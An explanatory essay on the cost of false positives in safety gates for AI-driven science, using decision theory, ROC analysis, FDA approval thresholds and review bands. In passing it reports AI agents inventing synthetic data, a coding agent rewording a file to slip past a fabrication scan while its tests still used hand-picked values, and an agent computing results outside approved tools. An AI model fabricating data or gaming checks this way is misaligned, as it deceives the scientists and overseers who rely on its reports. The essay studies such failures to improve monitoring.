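# The cost of false positives in safety gates for automated scientific discovery

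## What a safety gate is and how it can be wrong

Automated scientific discovery is research in which a machine does work that a scientist would otherwise do, such as reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment or writing up a result. Systems vary in how much of this work they do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agentic scientific systems, which plan and carry out research on a computer, from self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments within a set domain. King's robot Adam, which studied yeast genes, was the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Many recent systems are teams of AI agents, which are large language models that can call tools, such as a code interpreter or a laboratory instrument, and act on the results.

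Such agents can invent data, misuse an instrument or accept a dangerous request, so their builders add safety gates. A gate is a check that allows or stops a request, action, data point or result. Many gates compute a score and act when it passes a set threshold. A gate can be wrong by letting a bad item through (a miss) or by stopping a sound one (a false positive). False positives are harder to notice because a stopped item usually leaves no proof that it was sound, while a miss may show up later as an accident or a retraction.

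### One project, from request to written claim

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system complete enough to show where gates sit. The system analyses data from an X-ray satellite. One of its projects was to repeat a published measurement of the degree and angle of polarisation of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. The run took seven hours and cost US$55 in model calls.

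The project began with a written request from a human. The request concerned a distant black hole and posed no danger, and Zhou describes no hazard check at this stage. In biology or chemistry, a gate may well screen the request. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) screens each request with two detectors, one for its meaning and one for known tricks that get round safeguards, and rejects it if either detector flags it. Further monitors cover the agents' discussion, their use of tools and the finished paper.

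Agents called librarians then searched the literature. A number from a paper could enter a report only with its location in that paper. Some systems also gate the research idea. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) accepts an idea only after the agent has run at least three literature searches, and its code rejects any claim to be "first", because a short search cannot support one.

The analysis needed software that the system lacked, so a coding agent wrote six tools and extended a data loader. Each piece of code had to pass seven automatic checks. One ran the tests twice and required the same outcome. Another scanned the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. A language model from a different provider then reviewed the code, and the coding agent had five submissions before the attempt counted as a failure. Zhou uses "gate" only for the automatic checks, but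 the code review is also a gate in the general sense because it determines what may proceed.

The satellite had already taken the data, so the project needed no new experiment. When a system runs its own experiments, safety gates control what the agent can do with the equipment. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety relies on a trained person to notice when a reaction is about to run out of control. An automated laboratory may have nobody in the room. *PUDA* (2026), a control layer for self-driving laboratories, can check that a command exists and that the protocol is well formed before anything reaches the hardware. An agent can also wait for human approval before it heats a reactor or uses up samples. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) adds checks during the run, such as a cooling period before anyone handles a hot plate sealer.

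The last gate in the Cygnus project checked the written claims. A validator accepted a number only if it appeared in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or came with its location in a cited paper. The rule was strict because models can make up data. In a test that Zhou cites, seven models received tasks with empty or insufficient data and could not report a failure, and they produced synthetic data in 57% of runs. The Cygnus report passed the gate, and all 14 quantities in it agreed with the published values to within 3σ, three times the combined uncertainty.

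### Signals and responses

A gate may use a hazard signal, a provenance signal or an anomaly signal, and each goes wrong in its own way.

A hazard signal is a sign that an item could help cause harm. Anthropic's block on biology requests in its Claude Fable 5 model relies on such signals, but the gate detects the subject of a request more reliably than its purpose. Someone designing a treatment and someone planning an attack may ask about a drug-resistant virus in the same words.

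Provenance signals concern where an item came from and whether anyone can trace it. An untraceable value may still be correct, but weak provenance can make it unusable, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. In a later trial of the Cygnus request, with weaker models in the main roles, one agent computed two polarisation values in a command shell, outside the approved tools. No approved tool could fit the required model, and the final report listed both values as "not measured". The lead agent also had a scientific reason to leave them out, since the fit had not subtracted the background. Yet in another analysis the same system had judged that omission acceptable for sources as bright as Cygnus X-1.

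An anomaly signal measures how far an item differs from what was expected, so it can flag both broken detectors and discoveries. The Cygnus results show how much the threshold matters. The agents were asked to report any discrepancy above 3σ, and there was none. But ten of the 14 quantities describe the strength of the polarisation, and all ten came out low. A threshold of 2σ would have flagged six of them. According to Zhou, a companion study traced the shortfall to the way the analysis weighted events, so those six flags would have pointed to a real difference in method, not fabrication. Whether they count as false positives depends on whether the gate is meant to catch only fabrication or also differences in method.

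A gate can respond to a flagged item in several ways. The strictest is to block it, as in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), where a failed check halts the whole pipeline. The milder gates of Zhou and of Li and colleagues return the work to the agent with reasons. A fallback hands a flagged request to a less capable system instead of refusing it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar fallback for equipment, which would switch to a reduced mode of operation when measurements degrade or safety margins narrow, but this has not yet been tested on hardware.

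Escalation sends the item to a person or a slower check. DeBardeleben argues that a system requesting review should begin by explaining why it is doing so, because a long debate between agents can leave the supervisor unable to tell what the agents concluded. A gate can also hold an item for later. In Zhou's system, new tools stay on a working branch of the code until a human promotes them to the trusted branch.

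A gate's mildest response is to pass the item with a label. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research agents, lets a gate remove points only on evidence that others can verify. A suspicion without such evidence becomes a "review flag" and doesn't change the score. *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses on medical images, treats simulated data as a violation but logs harmless randomness, such as jitter in a plot, as a warning that doesn't block anything. A mistaken flag takes only a moment to read if it just adds a label, but it can end the work if it blocks the item.

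### Type I and type II errors

Statisticians have older names for the two errors, type I and type II. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. For a gate, the null hypothesis is "this item is sound", so a type I error stops good work and a type II error lets bad work through.

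Type I and type II errors are easy to confuse here because the research programme runs its own test, with a different null hypothesis from the gate's. For an astronomer searching for a time lag between two signals, the null hypothesis is that there is no lag. If the lag is real but a gate throws out the sound data that would have revealed it, the astronomer goes on believing there is no lag. This missed discovery is a type II error for the programme, and the same event is a type I error for the gate. A laboratory that tightens its gates to be "conservative" therefore guards against only one of its two risks.

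The literature on automated research can also cause confusion because some papers use "positive" to mean a valid result. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies checks on AI-written solutions to hard problems and calls a valid solution that the check stops a "false negative". *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI discovery, uses "false positive" for an invalid result that the verifier accepts, which would be a miss for a safety gate.

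The false positive rate is normally the share of sound items that a gate flags, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which ran AI reviewers on clean copies of scientific papers, uses the term for the share of flags that a panel judged clearly false. This share can rise even when the reviewer raises fewer false flags. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share rose from 9% to 13%.

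### Ten thousand results

The share of sound items that a gate flags can differ greatly from the share of its flags that are false. This is because of the base rate, the share of all items that are bad before any check. Suppose a system produces 10,000 results, 1% of them bad, and a gate flags 90% of the bad results and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
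| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The gate raises 585 flags, and 495 of them are false. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are bad, is 90/585, or about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false positive rate *f*:

PPV = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Sound results outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even if the gate wrongly flags only a small fraction of the sound results, they outnumber the bad ones it catches. If 10% of the results were bad, the same gate would have a positive predictive value of 67%. If only one in a thousand were bad, that value would fall below 2%. The gate still reduces the share of bad results from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand among those that pass. Whether that is worth interrupting 495 sound results depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

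The arithmetic also limits what can be learned from a seeded test, in which someone feeds a gate items of known status and counts its errors. Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and added 69 defect-free changes for comparison. The checks together stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but the code reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 defect-free changes, a false positive rate of 58%. Of the reviewer's 86 rejections, 46 were of defective code, so its positive predictive value in this test was 53%. About half of the test changes were defective by design. If one change in a hundred were defective, the same reviewer's positive predictive value would be under 2%.

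The 58% figure counts a change as sound if Zhou had planted no defect in it. Most of the objections to these changes named real weaknesses in the tests or the code, so a stricter standard of soundness would turn some of the false positives into true ones. Zhou also tried eight different models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. Zhou chose the model that caught the most defects, which also wrongly rejected the most clean changes.

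On hard research problems the base rate is reversed, because most candidate solutions are wrong. If the gate from the table screens 10,000 candidate proofs of which only 100 are valid, it stops 8,910 invalid proofs and 5 valid ones. Its flags are right 99.9% of the time, but it still blocks 5% of the valid proofs, so a high positive predictive value does not make a gate harmless. The gate also passes 95 valid proofs and 990 invalid ones, so human experts must check about 11 candidates for every valid proof they find. This figure, which a formula from Nie and colleagues also gives, grows quickly as valid solutions become rarer. *NOVA* argues for strictness because, as a system uses up the discoveries within its reach, a gate with a fixed miss rate can end up accepting more invalid results than new valid ones.

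Some false positives have causes other than a badly placed threshold. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs written by AI, between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections came from broken programs that rejected every case. The clinical manuscript gates found all 27 planted defects and raised no false flags on clean text, because their questions can be answered with a lookup or a sum. Zhou's phrase scan is also mechanical, but it uses phrases as a stand-in for fabrication, and its false rejections were the checks' most frequent error.

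### What a false positive costs

The least harmful outcome of a false positive is delay and some rework. The phrase scan rejected 52 of 386 submissions in Zhou's tool-writing trials, some of them wrongly, and Zhou accepts this because the coding agent can reword the text and try again. A false rejection by the code reviewer is worse because it uses up one of the five submissions and requires another review.

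When the submissions run out, the line of work stops. Zhou ran the Cygnus request three more times with the default models. Two runs recovered all 14 quantities. In the third, the reviewer rejected all five versions of the code, the lead agent reported that the capability was unavailable, and the final report covered only eight quantities. The reviewer objected to robustness problems, such as reusing stale output files, and its objections may well have been fair. The number of objections fell from four in the first rejection to two in the last, so the code was probably improving when the submissions ran out.

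In this case, the published values made it obvious that six numbers were missing. New research has no published values to compare against, so a gate that stops a real discovery may leave no sign that there was one. Lost discoveries may be the greatest harm from false positives and the hardest to measure.

False positives also reduce trust in the gate. In one of Zhou's sessions, the scan rejected a test file for containing the word "synthetic". The coding agent changed the wording and the file passed. The tests still wrote tables of hand-picked values, although the lead agent had earlier ruled that "a test never generates data". Rewording had become the standard response to a flag, and it worked just as well when the flag was correct. A similar effect in people is called alarm fatigue, a weaker or slower response to alarms after exposure to many of them.

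## Setting a threshold from costs, base rates and detection accuracy

Lowering a gate's threshold catches more bad items but also stops more sound ones. Decision theory gives the best threshold from estimates of how much harm each kind of error does, how common bad items are and how well the gate distinguishes bad items from sound ones. These estimates are hard to make for research, but every threshold, even one picked by feel, implies some values for them.

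### The expected-loss rule

Let *V* be the value lost when the gate blocks a sound item, and *L* the loss when it passes a bad one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has probability *p* of being bad, blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*V*, because the block is a mistake only if the item is sound. Passing it has an expected loss of *pL*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which rearranges to

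block when *p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) states that any classifier should assign each example to the class with the lowest expected cost, given the example's probability of belonging to each class.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *V*. If the two losses are equal, the gate should block anything more likely to be bad than sound. If *L* is 50 times *V*, it should block anything with a probability of being bad above 1/51, or about 2%. At 5,000 times *V*, the threshold is 0.02%. Blocking an item can therefore be right even when it is 97% likely to be sound. Of the items blocked at that probability, 97 in 100 will be sound, and the researchers may reasonably complain, but their complaints alone don't show that the threshold is wrong.

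*V* depends on what the gate does with a flagged item, so a gate that only attaches a warning label can have a much lower threshold than one that halts the pipeline. *V* should also include the attention each flag takes. This two-way rule leaves out the option of sending doubtful items to a person.

### How the base rate enters

Most gates produce a score, and someone has to turn that score into a probability. Bayes' rule does this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among bad items than among sound ones. Multiplying the odds that an item was bad before the check, *b*/(1 − *b*), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The expected-loss rule then becomes

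block when likelihood ratio > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*V* / *L*].

With a base rate of 1% and *V* = 1, the right-hand side is 99/*L*. At *L* = 50 it is about 2, so the gate should block an item if its score is at least twice as common among bad items as among sound ones. At *L* = 5,000 it is about 0.02, so the gate should block by default and pass only items whose scores are at least 50 times as common among sound items as among bad ones. The default changes from passing to blocking at *L* = 99, where the expected loss from an average item is the same whether the gate blocks it or passes it.

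*A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design and evaluation of robustness* derives the same comparison for medical trials. It also uses the fact that changing the prior probabilities can have the same effect as changing the costs. A gate that receives 1% bad items with *L* = 5,000 needs the same likelihood ratio as one that receives 50% bad items with *L* of about 50. Two laboratories with the same software and views about harm may thus need different thresholds because one receives more bad items.

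Ignoring a change in the base rate can cause a large error when a gate moves from testing into use. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of bad and sound items, and it gives a new item a 50% chance of being bad. Because half the training items were bad, that score is no evidence either way. In a stream where 1% of items are bad, the same item has a 1% chance of being bad. With *L* = 50 the gate should pass it, but someone using the uncorrected 50% would block it.

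### Separation, thresholds and the ROC curve

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and later spread to psychology, separates how well a detector discriminates from where its user sets the threshold. The simplest version assumes that the scores of sound and bad items follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Sound items average 0 and bad items average *d′* ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations. A larger *d′* means less overlap. The best threshold on the score is

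*x*\* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) ln[(1 − *b*)*V* / (*bL*)].

The midpoint between the two averages is *d′*/2. The logarithm raises the threshold from there when bad items are rare and lowers it when misses are very harmful. The table gives the results for 10,000 items with a base rate of 1% and *V* = 1.

| *d′* | *L* | Best threshold | Sound items flagged | Bad items caught | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
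| 2 | 50 | 1.34 | 9.0% | 74.5% | 2,170 |
| 2 | 5,000 | −0.96 | 83.2% | 99.85% | 9,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.17 | 1.5% | 96.6% | 320 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 15.4% | 99.86% | 2,240 |

At *d′* = 2 and *L* = 50, the best threshold flags about 9% of sound items and catches about 75% of bad ones. It lets the other quarter through because catching them would block sound work worth more than the harm prevented. When *L* rises to 5,000, the best threshold flags about 83% of sound items and catches 99.8% of bad ones. Errors at this threshold cost 9,000 units, compared with 9,900 for blocking everything, so running the project with this gate is only slightly better than shutting it down.

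Doubling *d′* to 4 cuts the flagged share of sound items from 83% to about 15%, at nearly the same catch rate. Raising the weaker detector's threshold until it flagged only 15% of sound items would lower the catch rate to 84%, and 16 of the 100 bad items would get through, at a cost of 5,000 each. When misses are very expensive, a laboratory whose gate flags too many sound items has much more to gain from a better detector than from a different threshold.

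Plotting the catch rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the gate along this curve, while improving the detector raises the whole curve. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best point is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the blocking rule. With *L* = 5,000, the curve is almost flat at that point, and catching another 0.1% of the bad items would mean flagging at least another 5% of the sound ones.

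The same reasoning can show which costs would justify a given threshold. The example gate that flagged 5% of sound results and caught 90% of bad ones has a *d′* of about 2.9 under the normal model. With a 1% base rate, its threshold is optimal only if a miss costs about 58 times as much as a false positive. Someone who thinks the true ratio is nearer 500 should lower the threshold. Zhou's choice of the strictest code reviewer makes more sense if misses do a lot of harm or false positives do little, and most false positives did little harm because the coding agent could resubmit.

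Real scores may not follow normal curves. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured the trade-off between false positives and misses on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan set the cost at 1 for sending a safe action to a human, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that nobody should allow. The policy with the lowest cost sent almost everything to the human. Avoiding every miss required flagging close to 100% of the safe actions.

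The result depended on the base rate as well as the costs. In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so letting them all run would cost 1,810 units and stopping them all would cost 73. In ordinary work, far more of an agent's actions would be safe, and the lowest-cost threshold would probably be higher. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice, and that a less extreme ratio would shift the lowest-cost threshold away from escalating everything.

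### Fixing one error rate instead

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a different way to choose a threshold in the 1930s, in which the user caps one error rate and then finds the test that minimizes the other. They proved that the best such test also compares a likelihood ratio with a cut-off. The gate is therefore on the same ROC curve as before, but the cap determines the point on it, and the user doesn't need to know the base rate or how bad each error is.

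With *d′* = 2, a gate that caps false positives at 5% catches 64% of bad items. Capping misses at 1% means flagging 63% of sound items. These rates don't depend on how harmful a miss is, but choosing a cap still implies a judgement about that harm relative to the harm of a false positive. With a base rate of 1%, the 5% cap minimises expected loss only if a miss is about 27 times as harmful as a false positive. If bad items become ten times rarer, keeping the 5% cap amounts to treating each miss as ten times as harmful as before.

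The Neyman–Pearson approach is defensible when nobody can estimate the base rate, or when the people affected cannot agree on how harmful each kind of error is. It also suits gates that face attackers, who can change the base rate at will but cannot easily change the gate's false positive rate on honest work. Outsiders can easily check a cap on an error rate, for example by using a seeded test to see whether a laboratory keeps its promise to miss no more than 1% of known hazards. A cap on the number of flags may simply reflect how many the reviewers can handle.

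A cap on one error does not limit the other. In Turan's data, the gate flagged nearly every safe action at the Neyman–Pearson point with no misses. Setting a cap also still requires prior judgement. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) points out that designers of conventional clinical trials, which cap one error rate, use earlier information to choose the sample size. Minimising expected loss is the better method when both errors happen often enough for someone to estimate their costs, and when the institution that sets the threshold is accountable for both. Even rough estimates will then show whether a threshold is badly wrong, because *L* enters the formula through a logarithm.

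### Why the average false positive rate misleads in science

In research, sound items differ in value and in how likely they are to raise a flag, but the calculations so far treat them as equal in both. Discoveries are usually unexpected, so an anomaly gate will tend to flag them more often than routine work.

Suppose that 99 of the 9,900 sound results in the earlier example of 10,000 are discoveries. If the gate flags discoveries at the same 5% rate as other sound results, it stops about 5 of them, but if it flags 40% of them, it stops about 40. The average false positive rate rises only from 5% to about 5.3%, because 9,801 of the 9,900 sound results are routine. A laboratory that monitors only the average could lose eight times as many discoveries without noticing.

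The 40% is an illustration, but an ordinary gate could produce it. Under the normal model, the gate flags 40% of discoveries if their scores average 1.4 standard deviations above those of routine results. Bad results average 2.9 standard deviations above routine ones, so the discoveries would score about halfway between the two, roughly where one would expect surprising but correct results to be.

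Discoveries are also worth more, which changes the best threshold. Suppose a discovery is worth 100 units and a routine result is worth one. Discoveries make up 1% of all sound results but about 3.6% of those scoring right at the threshold, so the average value of a sound result is 2 units overall and 4.6 units at the threshold. If every sound result were worth one unit, the threshold would be right for a miss that costs about 60 units. With discoveries worth 100, a miss would have to cost about 275 units to justify the same threshold. The *V* in the rule should therefore be the value of sound items similar to the one being judged, and for an anomaly gate that value rises with the score.

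Raising the threshold so that the gate blocks fewer discoveries will also let more bad results through, so adding a second kind of evidence may help more. For example, a provenance signal might show that a surprising reading came from a detector that passed its calibration that morning. A seeded test whose sound items are all routine work measures only the false positive rate for routine work. To estimate the rate for discoveries, testers could include past discoveries as they first appeared, before anyone had confirmed them.

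### Deriving a threshold for drug approval

Drug regulation is a worked example of setting a threshold from costs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts as a gate between a company's clinical trial and the market. Its usual standard allows a trial at most a 2.5% chance of success under the null hypothesis that the drug has no effect. In this literature, a "type I error" therefore means approving an ineffective drug, which for a gate is a miss. The gate's false positive is rejecting an effective drug.

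In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the type I error rate that would minimise expected harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the optimal rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

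Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out an earlier version of the method in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They took the harm of each kind of error from a national study of the burden of disease, on a scale where 0 means no loss of health and 1 means death. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, so they set this harm at 0.07 per patient, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so they set that harm at the severity of the disease itself. The severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the harm from side effects, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which doctors could already treat.

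The model also includes harm during the trial. Patients in the trial may take a useless drug, and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of the drugs that reach a trial are effective, and that an effective drug improves the measured outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation. They then chose the threshold and trial size together.

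| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

For comparison, a conventional trial of the same drug with 1,150 patients per arm and the 2.5% standard would reject 15% of effective drugs. This calculation uses the same equal-variance normal formula as the *d′* example, with *d′* growing with the square root of the number of patients. The best trial has a *d′* of about 2.8 for pancreatic cancer and 4.3 for prostate cancer. A larger trial would increase *d′* for pancreatic cancer, but patients would die while waiting for the results.

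The results depend heavily on the assumed share of candidate drugs that work. For pancreatic cancer, raising that share from 50% to 60% raises the best type I error from 27.9% to 51.2%. Most of the increase comes from using a smaller trial, because delay does more harm when drugs are more likely to work. If the trial stays at 1,027 patients per arm, the best type I error rises only to about 33%. Montazerhodjat and Lo call the 50/50 assumption inefficient, since the FDA knows enough about past and current drugs to make a better estimate.

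Setting the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the full severity of the disease is more doubtful, because it assumes the drug would remove the whole burden. *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) cites a review of 71 approvals for solid tumours that found a median survival gain of 2.1 months. If a typical drug for pancreatic cancer removed a tenth of the burden, rejecting it would do about as much harm as approving a useless one. Montazerhodjat and Lo's equations would then give a best type I error of about 4%, much closer to the usual standard than to 28%.

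Kemp and Prasad were replying to a 2017 follow-up that applied the method to cancer trials. They mainly object that the 2.5% accounts only for chance in a perfectly run trial. By their account, a third of cancer drugs win approval on trials with no control group, and two-thirds on a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage. Other trials compare the new drug with one that doctors have already abandoned. In signal detection terms, these flaws raise the scores of ineffective drugs, so more of them pass than the threshold implies. This doesn't refute the expected-loss rule, but a threshold calculated for clean data will be too lenient for biased data. The same would apply to an AI system's results if the system had tried many analyses and reported the best one.

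### When the threshold changes what people submit

The drug analysis treats the base rate as fixed, but a lenient gate may attract worse submissions. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, model a company that pays *C* for a trial and earns *R* if the regulator approves the drug. If an ineffective drug's chance of approval exceeds *C*/*R*, the company can expect to profit from testing a drug it knows is ineffective. Such drugs are plentiful. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every one they take to the final stage of trials.

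In their worked example, 1% of companies have a promising drug, a trial costs 1 and approval pays 100. When the type I error rate is set just below 1%, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3% of approved drugs are useless. At 1%, the other companies run trials too, and the useless share rises to about 93%. A calculation that assumed a fixed base rate would miss this, because the small change in the threshold also changes the base rate among the drugs tested.

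This is a serious problem when the type I error rate is near 28%. If a trial costs $50 million, the figure Bates and colleagues use, a company could profit from testing a useless drug for pancreatic cancer whenever approval would bring in more than about $180 million. They concede that their model exaggerates this incentive, since insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with little benefit and patients may sue. The deterrent is weaker in automated research, because an AI system that can produce and submit another result for a few dollars has a very small *C*. Even a strict gate may therefore receive many poor submissions unless submitters are penalized for each rejection.

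Bates and colleagues think the FDA is too strict with many drugs. Requiring two successful trials at the usual standard lets through only one in 1,600 ineffective drugs. By their formula, the useless share of approvals is then at most about 1% for drugs worth $1 billion and 13% for drugs worth $10 billion. They would accept 25%, because rejecting an effective drug usually harms society more than approving a useless one. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which assumes a trial costs $200 million, also suggests a looser standard for less lucrative drugs. For a drug worth $100 billion, the formula of Bates and colleagues sets no useful limit.

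Regulators have begun to allow thresholds based on the costs of errors. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), keeps a 2.5% false positive rate as the default for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, it allows success criteria that minimise expected loss, which may reflect how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies would have to justify such criteria explicitly.

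The FDA has meanwhile loosened its gate in another way, by requiring fewer trials. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study. In February 2026 the agency made one main trial, plus confirmatory evidence, its default requirement (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Vinay Prasad, the 2017 critic mentioned earlier, was one of the two officials who announced the change. If each trial has a 2.5% false positive rate, requiring one trial would pass one in 40 ineffective drugs, while requiring two would pass one in 1,600. Prasad and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, responded to this kind of concern by saying that even several trials can mislead if their controls or outcome measures are poor. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, objected that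 they had not shown the data behind the decision.

### One significance level for everyone?

Statisticians and scientists have had a similar argument about research in general. By convention, many fields treat a result as statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering this level to 0.5% for claims of new discoveries, partly because of base rates. If there were one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and tests detected every true effect, a third of the significant results would be false at the 5% level, compared with about one in twenty at the 0.5% level.

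The stricter level also stops more true findings. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at 0.5%. Restoring the 80% takes about 70% more participants, which a large laboratory may be able to recruit but a researcher studying a rare disease may not.

Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that no single level suits all research, and that scientists should justify the level they choose when they design a study. The drug analysis supports their main point, because the best type I error rate ranges from about 1% to 28% across the diseases it lists. But changing one debatable assumption about pancreatic cancer raised the best rate from 28% to 51%, and changing another lowered it to about 4%. A team that wants a lenient threshold could probably find assumptions to support it, and a common level protects against that.

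Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest a way to keep thresholds flexible without letting an interested party choose them. Patients, doctors, companies and others would advise on the losses from each type of error, but only FDA officials would decide on each drug. The same conflict of interest arises with a research gate, because the scientists who lose *V* when it blocks sound work are seldom the only people exposed to *L*. The scientists and the others exposed to *L* could estimate the losses before the gate goes into use, and someone who answers to both groups could set the threshold.

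## Human review, chains of checks and catastrophic losses

If a miss causes a loss of 1,000 units and a false positive causes a loss of 10, the expected-loss rule blocks every item with more than about a 1% chance of being bad, and it treats an item with a 2% chance the same as one with a 95% chance. A person who reviewed the doubtful items could release much of the sound work among them, but reviewers cost money and make mistakes.

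### Two thresholds instead of one

Let *r* be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer never errs. Passing an item has an expected loss of *pL* and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*V*, as before. Reviewing it costs *r* whether the item turns out to be bad or sound. The cheapest choice is to

- pass when *p* < *r*/*L*,
- review when *p* lies between *r*/*L* and 1 − *r*/*V*,
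- block when *p* > 1 − *r*/*V*.

With *V* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and *r* = 1, the gate should pass items with a risk below 0.1%, send those up to 90% for review and block the rest. A person now reviews most of the range that the two-way rule blocked, as well as some items that it passed. Review reduces expected loss most at the old 1% threshold, where passing and blocking each have an expected loss of about 9.9 units. The two thresholds meet when *r* reaches that value, and above it no item is worth reviewing.

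The classical source, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. Chow's "reject" means declining to decide, so it corresponds to escalating an item, not blocking it. In the simplest version, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, either error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*, so the probability thresholds are *c* and 1 − *c*. The decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls. At *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both are above the upper threshold of 80%.

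A gate's probabilities therefore have to be accurate mainly near 0.1% and 90%. Accuracy near 0.1% is hard to check, because a tester would need many thousands of items of known status to confirm that one in a thousand is bad. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* tested Chow's rule on remote-sensing images and found that it is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and that separate thresholds for each class did better.

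Review may also cost more for sound items than for bad ones, since delay is a loss only when the work is sound. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this case. If a review costs 4 units for a sound item and 1 for a bad one, the review band in the example shrinks slightly, to between 0.4% and 86%.

### When reviewers err or are few

Reviewer error shrinks the band much more. Let *m* be the share of bad items that the reviewer clears, and *f* the share of sound items that the reviewer stops. The thresholds become

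pass below (*r* + *fV*) / [(1 − *m*)*L* + *fV*]

block above [(1 − *f*)*V* − *r*] / [(1 − *f*)*V* + *mL*].

The table uses the same costs as before and sets *m* and *f* equal.

| Reviewer's error rate | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.16% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 0.37% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The upper threshold falls quickly because each bad item that the reviewer clears adds a loss of 1,000 units. A reviewer who stopped 5% of sound items but never cleared a bad one would leave the threshold at 89%. To rescue more sound work, a laboratory should therefore first reduce how often its reviewers clear bad items, even though its researchers will complain about the sound items that reviewers stop.

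Doctors face the same choice when they can treat, test or do neither, with treatment as the precaution. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports thresholds that other researchers inferred from doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. If they had no test, the doctors would treat an unstable hospital patient for tuberculosis outside the brain at a probability of 3.4%. If they had a rapid but imperfect test, testing made sense at probabilities between 0.08% and 23%. Including the cost of the test would narrow this range.

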